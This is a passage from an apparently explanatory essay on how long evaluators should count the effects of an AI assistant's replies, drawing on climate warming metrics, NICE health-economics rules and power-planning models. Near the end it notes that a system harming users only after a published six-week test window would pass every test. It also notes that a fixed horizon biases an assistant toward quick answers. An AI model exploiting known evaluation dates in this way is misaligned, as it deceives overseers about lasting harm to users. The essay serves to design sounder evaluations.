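None of these trials tested whether people who let an AI settle moral questions gradually stop settling them themselves, as the student might. The closest evidence comes from a study of 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, in which Sharma and colleagues rated how far users handed over moral judgements. In moderate cases, the user regularly treated the AI as the judge of right and wrong, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person". In severe cases, the user relied on it systematically and might say "I only trust your ethical guidance". Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, or between 150 and 1,500 in the one-week sample.

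The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%, but they found no cases of distorted value judgements. The absence of such cases is only weak evidence that this distortion is rare, because someone who has fully adopted an AI's view of right and wrong will usually think it is their own and so won't express regret.

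Each record covers a single conversation, so it can't show whether the user still held the AI's view a week later, whether they came back with the next dilemma, or what they would have decided alone. Sharma and colleagues did find that moderate and severe cases of all kinds became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. But this increase doesn't show that any individual became more dependent, and the researchers don't know what caused it. The users who gave ratings may have changed over that time.

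To measure how long these effects last, researchers would need to follow the same people, with their consent, and ask about their decisions outside the chat. They could also randomly assign some users an assistant that asks questions instead of giving verdicts. If, months later, the people who had received verdicts still found it harder to reach their own view, that would be evidence of a lasting habit.

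### Decay or a floor

The share left at one follow-up says little about the total effect. Suppose 40% of an effect is left after each month, so that after t months it is 0.4^t of its original size. Added up over all time, it is worth 1/ln(2.5), or about 1.09 months at full strength. The share of this total that falls within the first T months is 1 − 0.4^T. It reaches 95% when

T = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.4) ≈ 3.3 months.

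A reading of 40% after one month fits an effect that fades at a constant rate, but it also fits one that falls quickly and then levels off. If the effect fades at a constant rate, an evaluator who stopped counting after 3.3 months would miss very little. If 14% of the effect never fades, it adds the equivalent of 1.7 months at full strength every year, so the undiscounted total grows without limit and no finite horizon covers 95% of it.

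In one possible intermediate case, 55% of the effect would disappear within the first month and the rest would fade by 11% a month. The table shows how much would be left in each case.

| Time since the conversation | Steady decay: 0.4^t | Fast, then slow: 0.45 × 0.89^t from month 1 | Floor: 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.3^t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 months | 6% | 32% | 16% |
| 10 months | 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
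| 24 months | almost 0 | 3% | 14% |
| Horizon that covers 95% of the total | 3.3 months | about 2 years | none |

The three curves are the same after one month. Together, the two studies of political attitudes are evidence against the first curve, steady decay, under which an initial effect of 12.9 points would fall to about 0.13 points after five months and almost nothing after ten. The measured effect was 1.9 points, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The comparison isn't exact because the studies used different AI models and partly different issues, but the decay almost certainly slows down. The other two curves fit both studies equally well but imply very different horizons.

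Further follow-ups could distinguish the curves. After three months, the second curve predicts an effect of 4.1 points and the third 2.1. A study as precise as the ten-month follow-up would probably detect that difference. After two years, the predictions are 0.4 and 1.8 points, and researchers would need about twice as many people to tell them apart. It would therefore be reasonable to measure the effect immediately after the conversation, then after one week, one month, three months, ten months and two years. The early measurements would show how fast the effect first drops, and the last two would show whether the remainder is still falling.

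Even this couldn't prove that a floor is permanent. An effect that faded by 1% a month would fall from 14% to about 12% between the last two dates, a change too small to detect. The evaluator could conclude only that the effect lasts for years, which may be enough to choose a horizon.

Each follow-up date also needs its own comparison group, because opinions drift without any AI. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) compared the change over two weeks after persuasive conversations with the change after a neutral one. Questioning a different random group on each date would be better still, since asking people about their values can itself shift their answers. For values, the last follow-up may have to come after more than two years, because people's underlying priorities normally change slowly.

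## Rules for fixing a horizon

Follow-up studies show how long an effect has lasted so far, but an evaluator still has to decide when to stop counting it. Climate scientists, health economists and operations researchers (who use mathematics to plan systems such as power grids) face the same decision and have adopted different rules.

### A date fixed by convention

A tonne of methane traps much more heat than a tonne of carbon dioxide, but methane breaks down within a few decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. To compare the two, governments use the global warming potential, which is the heat a tonne of a gas traps over a chosen period divided by the heat a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. This measure has a hard cut-off because it excludes any heat trapped after the period ends.

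The table gives figures from the latest assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate science.

| Gas | Lifetime (years) | Over 20 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane from fossil fuels | 11.8 | 82.5 | 29.8 | 10.0 |
| Nitrous oxide | 109 | 273 | 273 | 130 |
| PFC-14, an industrial gas | 50,000 | 5,301 | 7,380 | 10,587 |

A longer horizon makes methane look less harmful relative to carbon dioxide, and PFC-14 more harmful. Suppose a government can prevent the release of either one tonne of methane or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Preventing the methane does more good over 20 years but less over 100. The choice of horizon matters more here than the scientific uncertainty. Allowing for error, a tonne of methane is equivalent to about 57 to 108 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and 19 to 41 tonnes over 100, and 50 tonnes is outside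 both ranges.

"Over 100 years" is also ambiguous. Global warming potential compares gases by the total heat they trap over the period, while another metric, global temperature-change potential, compares them by how much warmer they make the world at the end of it. For methane from fossil fuels, the temperature-change potential at 100 years is 7.5, about a quarter of the warming potential. Similarly, a score can count every state along a path or only the last one.

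A hundred years is the usual horizon for comparing greenhouse gases, but nobody has a strong argument for it. Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, suggest it caught on partly because it was the middle of the three periods in the IPCC's first assessment. They quote a later assessment as finding "no scientific argument for selecting 100 years compared with other choices". In its latest assessment, the IPCC recommends no metric, because the right choice depends on the purpose of the comparison and which dates matter to the people making it. Even so, the IPCC uses the 100-year values when it adds up emissions of different gases.

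Sarofim and Giordano calculated which discount rate the convention implies. They simulated the release of equal masses of methane and carbon dioxide, and estimated the warming from each and the resulting economic damage, which they assumed to rise with the square of the temperature change. They discounted the damage at many different rates and, for each rate, looked for the warming-potential horizon that gives the same ratio between the two gases. The 100-year horizon matches a rate of 3.3% a year, with a likely range of 2.7% to 4.1%. The 20-year horizon matches 12.6%, far above what most economists recommend, although some supporters of that horizon justify it by the urgency of avoiding climate tipping points instead.

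The match depends on the assumptions. An earlier calculation that Sarofim and Giordano cite put the rate for 100 years at 1.75%. The match also holds only for the ratio between two gases, and doesn't mean that damage after a century is negligible. At a rate of 3%, a tenth of the discounted damage from carbon dioxide comes more than 157 years later. The 3.3% rate is for economic damage, so an evaluator can't use it for a score of values served, for the same reasons that rule out discounting such a score for economic growth.

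The method does transfer, however. The assistant's verdict scores zero if an evaluator stops counting after four weeks, and also if the evaluator counts all six weeks but applies a discount of about 17% a week. An evaluator who would never defend that discount should be uneasy about the four-week cut-off too.

A convention that set the same horizon for every action would make scores for different AI systems comparable, and it would be hard to adjust in anyone's favour. But no single horizon suits every action. Six weeks is more than enough for a restaurant recommendation but too short for political persuasion, which has had a measurable effect on attitudes five to ten months later.

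### Long enough to capture the differences

NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to pay for, requires a horizon "long enough to reflect all important differences in costs or outcomes" between the treatments being compared. If one treatment helps people live longer, or has benefits that last for the rest of their lives, the horizon is usually a lifetime. A shorter horizon is acceptable if the treatments don't differ in their effect on survival and their other differences end fairly soon.

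The rule concerns differences between options, so a lasting effect that they all share doesn't lengthen the horizon. If the friendship will be strained for a year whatever the assistant replies, the evaluator can leave the strain out. YHEC's *Time horizon* (2016), a guide from a health economics consultancy, adds that costs and health outcomes should have the same horizon. An evaluator would break this rule by counting the student's relief for one week and the later losses for six, or the reverse.

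Clinical trials rarely last a lifetime, so analysts fit statistical models to the trial data and project the results forward. NICE asks for several scenarios with different assumptions about later effects. These must include one in which the treatment brings no further benefit once patients stop using it, but others can be more optimistic. Analysts must also project the baseline. Most people's health declines with age, so patients' expected quality of life must be lowered over time in line with the general population. For AI, the equivalent is to allow for how people's values would have drifted without the action.

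We can extrapolate the student's case in the same way. The table compares the verdict with a reply that changes nothing, using the student's weekly level averaged over a year.

| Assumption about weeks 7 to 52 | Average level over the year |
|---|---|
| The loss disappears at once | +0.01 |
| The loss shrinks by 10% a week | −0.03 |
| The loss is permanent | −0.17 |
| The student recovers by 0.1 a week, up to +0.3 | +0.25 |

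Assuming that a new drug has no effect after the data end is cautious, because the company's case depends on lasting benefits. But the same assumption about the assistant's verdict is the most generous one apart from full recovery, because the benefit comes first and the harm later. A cautious evaluator should therefore assume that harms continue after the data end but benefits do not.

A sensitivity analysis varies an uncertain assumption to see when the conclusion changes. In this case, the verdict does equal harm and good over the year if the remaining loss shrinks by 40% a week, and more harm than good if the loss shrinks more slowly. The evaluator then only has to judge whether the loss is shrinking by at least 40% a week, which is much easier than predicting what will happen to the student. A few more weekly measurements might settle it.

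NICE also grades the evidence for using an early measurement in place of a late outcome. The weakest grade requires only a plausible biological link between the two. The middle grade requires a consistent association, and the strongest requires randomised trials in which the treatment's effect on the early measurement matched its effect on the late outcome. Thumbs-up ratings would rank low on this scale as a measure of lasting benefit. In the shopping experiment, two assistants received almost equal first ratings, although one left far more customers with regrets.

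The rule's main weakness is that someone has to decide which differences count as "important". For a change in a whole society's values, the rule might require a horizon of centuries, for which nobody has data. NICE can end its horizon when the patients have died, but the effects of AI on what people value have no such natural limit.

### When looking further can't change the ranking

In operations research, the decision horizon is the shortest horizon beyond which looking further ahead no longer changes which action ranks first. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews its role in computer models used to choose which power stations a country should build over several decades.

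Any model that stops at a fixed date makes increasingly short-sighted choices as the date approaches. A wind farm built five years before the end bears its full construction cost but gets credit for only five years of electricity, so a gas plant, which is cheap to build and expensive to run, looks better than it should. An assistant on a six-week horizon would have the same bias in the last week. Helping a student reason through a problem takes effort immediately and pays off mostly after the horizon ends, so giving a quick answer would look better.

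Modellers can reduce these distortions by crediting the wind farm with a residual value at the end, which works like a terminal value, but some distortion usually remains. Running the model past the last year of interest is more reliable. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues found that only 15 of 181 sufficiently transparent studies did this.

Two options whose costs both rise steadily illustrate the decision horizon. The second option's cost also swings above and below the first's by a fixed amount, so which option is cheaper depends on the year in which the model stops adding up costs. With no discounting, the cheaper option keeps changing indefinitely, and there is no decision horizon. At a discount rate of 3%, later swings count for less and less, and the choice settles after about 17 years. At −1%, which gives later costs more weight, the swings grow. The effective horizon at 3% is about 34 years,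 twice the decision horizon, so one can't be used in place of the other.

A higher discount rate shortens the decision horizon and makes the calculation easier, but that is a bad reason for choosing one, because the rate also determines how much people in the future count. Seen from 2010, a cost of €1,000 in 2050 counts as €671 at 1%, €142 at 5% and €22 at 10%.

Evaluators can work out a stopping point without knowing the future if they can limit how much the two actions can still differ. Suppose one action leads by L after T steps, and the actions can differ by at most d in any later step. As with any cut-off, everything after step T can then change the gap by at most

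γ^T × d ÷ (1−γ).

Suppose one action leads another by L after T steps, and their undiscounted scores differ by at most d at each later step. With a discount factor of γ, later steps can change the lead by at most dγ^T/(1 − γ). If this limit is less than L, the ranking is final. For example, when d = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.9^T, which is 0.53 after six steps and 0.48 after seven, so if one action leads by 0.5 after seven steps, later steps cannot change the ranking.

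| Discount factor γ | Steps needed for a lead of 0.5 to be final |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 1 | no number is enough |

The last row assumes that later differences don't fade. Without discounting or fading, a difference of 0.1 a step cancels a lead of 0.5 in five steps and a lead of 100 in a thousand. Fading can replace discounting. If the largest possible difference starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 10% a step, seven steps are again enough, even though every date has equal weight. Fading is a better basis for a stopping point than discounting, because follow-up studies can test whether effects fade. But the effects have to fade completely, because a permanent difference of only 0.01 a step overturns a lead of 0.5 after 51 steps.

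For the student, at γ = 0.9, the verdict scores only 0.07 below a reply that changes nothing after six weeks. If any later week could still make a difference of 0.1, an evaluator can't be certain until week 26 that the verdict won't regain the lead, even if nothing more happens. A long horizon is inconvenient but reasonable when scores are this close, and an evaluator who can't wait can report that the result isn't final.

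The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of d. On a scale from −1 to 1, two actions could in principle lead to levels 2 apart, and setting d to 2 instead of 0.1 raises the number of steps from 7 to 36. The bound also assumes that one set of standards applies throughout. If an action can change people's values, d must cover the ratings of every version of a person whose standards the score might use. Bob rated the same videos at −100 before his conversion and +100 after it, so d would be very large in his case.

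Research on batteries suggests when a small d is plausible. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) studies when to charge a battery and when to sell its power. A battery that can fill and empty within hours doesn't need a forecast for next week, because today's decision hardly limits what it can do then. A slower battery needs a longer plan. By the same logic, advice that people can easily reverse needs a shorter horizon than advice they can't take back. For example, a bad restaurant booking affects one evening, but a report of cheating may affect every later week.

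de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the best planning horizon for a battery gets shorter as forecasts get worse, much as Jiang and colleagues found in their random worlds. Here too, the result is about planning and gives an evaluator no reason to stop measuring early.

### Scoring at several dates

An evaluator can also avoid choosing a single date. Klassen and colleagues describe a general scheme with three parts. The first measures how well things have gone for each person so far, the second selects the dates that count, and the third combines the measurements from those dates into one score. They distinguish three kinds of evaluation:

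- A long-term evaluation uses only the last date.
- A periodic evaluation uses every tenth step, for example, and ignores the steps in between.
- An anytime evaluation uses every step.

In one example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends. The evaluator counts how many dinners have suited each friend and multiplies the five counts. This product, called Nash welfare, is high only if nobody does badly. To evaluate periodically, the evaluator calculates the product after every ten dinners and multiplies the results, as though each friend at each date were a separate person.

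Suppose each restaurant suits exactly one of the five friends, and there are two plans for 20 dinners. The even plan gives every friend two suitable dinners in the first ten and two in the second ten. The uneven plan gives them 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 in the first ten, then brings everyone to four in the second ten.

| Evaluation | Even plan | Uneven plan |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term (after 20 dinners) | 1,024 | 1,024 |
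| Periodic (after 10 and 20) | 32,768 | 12,288 |
| Anytime (after every dinner) | 0 | 0 |

The long-term evaluation doesn't reflect that three friends had to wait. The anytime evaluation is useless here because after the first dinner four friends have had nothing they like, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Klassen and colleagues warn that a high anytime score may be impossible, depending on how the evaluator combines the dates. The periodic evaluation works because ten dinners are enough to give everyone a turn. The period should therefore be as long as a fair system needs to do that.

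When we average over several dates, an evaluator can still choose the sign of the result by choosing how often to measure. The student's level over the six weeks is +0.3, +0.2, +0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. The average is +0.05 if we measure every week, 0 if we measure every second week, −0.05 if we measure every third week and −0.2 if we measure only at the end. Using the worst level instead of the average gives −0.2 in all four cases, but it ignores how long the bad period lasted.

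Publishing the separate scores is often more informative. Sarofim and Giordano mention a proposal to state the 20-year and 100-year warming potentials side by side. If one action is ahead at every date, the choice among those dates doesn't matter. If the lead changes, the evaluator can report when. For example, if the alternative to the verdict is asking questions, and the questions bring a gain of 0.1 a week from the second week on, then the verdict is ahead for two weeks and the questions are ahead from the third. People who care about the student's situation beyond the first two weeks can then see which reply to prefer without agreeing on an exact horizon.

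An evaluator can also report short-lived and lasting effects separately. Collins and Frame (2021), in *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis*, point out that reporting long-lived and short-lived gases separately would make temperature projections clearer. According to the IPCC, adding all gases together at their 100-year values can leave an ambiguity of up to 0.17°C in pathways that limit warming to 2°C. For an AI system, this would mean reporting temporary changes in satisfaction separately from changes that seem permanent, such as the loss of a skill or a shift in values. Readers would still have to weigh the two, but an arbitrary date would no longer determine the weights.

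### Picking the flattering date

Scores from different dates can support different decisions, so when a developer must either release a system or hold it back, someone has to decide which date takes priority. Making that choice after seeing the results is dangerous, because a developer could report the student's score from the first week, a critic could report the one from the sixth, and both would be accurate.

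The choice of horizon changes how much methane appears to matter. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?* notes that people increasingly quote the 20-year figure because it is so much higher than the usual one. Some governments have proposed the temperature metric at 100 years, which makes methane look much less important. Depending on the choice, a tonne of methane counts as anything from 7.5 to 82.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Both sides have serious arguments, since some people care most about warming in the next few decades and others about the final temperature, but an outsider can't easily tell whether someone chose a metric on principle or because it was convenient.

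Testing on several dates also raises the risk of a false positive. Suppose an assistant has no effect, and an evaluator tests for one on five dates, with a 5% risk of a false positive each time. If the tests are independent, the risk of at least one false positive is 23%. Repeated measurements of the same people are not independent, so the real risk would usually be lower, but it would still exceed 5%.

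As a safeguard, NICE requires every company to submit a "reference case", an analysis that uses the same prescribed methods, including the rule for the horizon and a discount rate of 3.5% a year for both costs and health. A company may add analyses with other methods, but it must justify them, keep them clearly separate and estimate how much difference they make. For example, NICE won't accept a lower discount rate just because it makes a treatment look better, but it will consider 1.5% if the treatment is for people who would otherwise die or live with very severe impairment, is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and is likely to have benefits that last a very long time.

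An AI evaluator could publish the main horizon, the discount factor and the follow-up dates before collecting any data, then add other horizons as labelled extras. The main horizon would be more credible if someone other than the developer chose it. Publishing the dates is risky if the developer trains or selects systems on the results, because a system that causes harm only in the seventh week will pass every six-week test. The evaluator could reduce this risk by drawing some of the follow-up dates at random, using a method published in advance so that the evaluator still can't choose the dates.

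A comparison of horizons can be biased if the test has its own horizon. Sarofim and Giordano describe a study that used 20-year, 100-year and 500-year warming potentials to plan emission cuts, then compared the cost of meeting a climate target in 2100. The 20-year and 100-year plans cost within 4% of each other, and the 500-year plan cost 18% more. But the simulation ended in 2100, so it left out most of the later benefits that a 500-year horizon is meant to capture. An evaluator would make the same mistake by comparing six-week and one-year scores on how well they predict users' satisfaction after two months.
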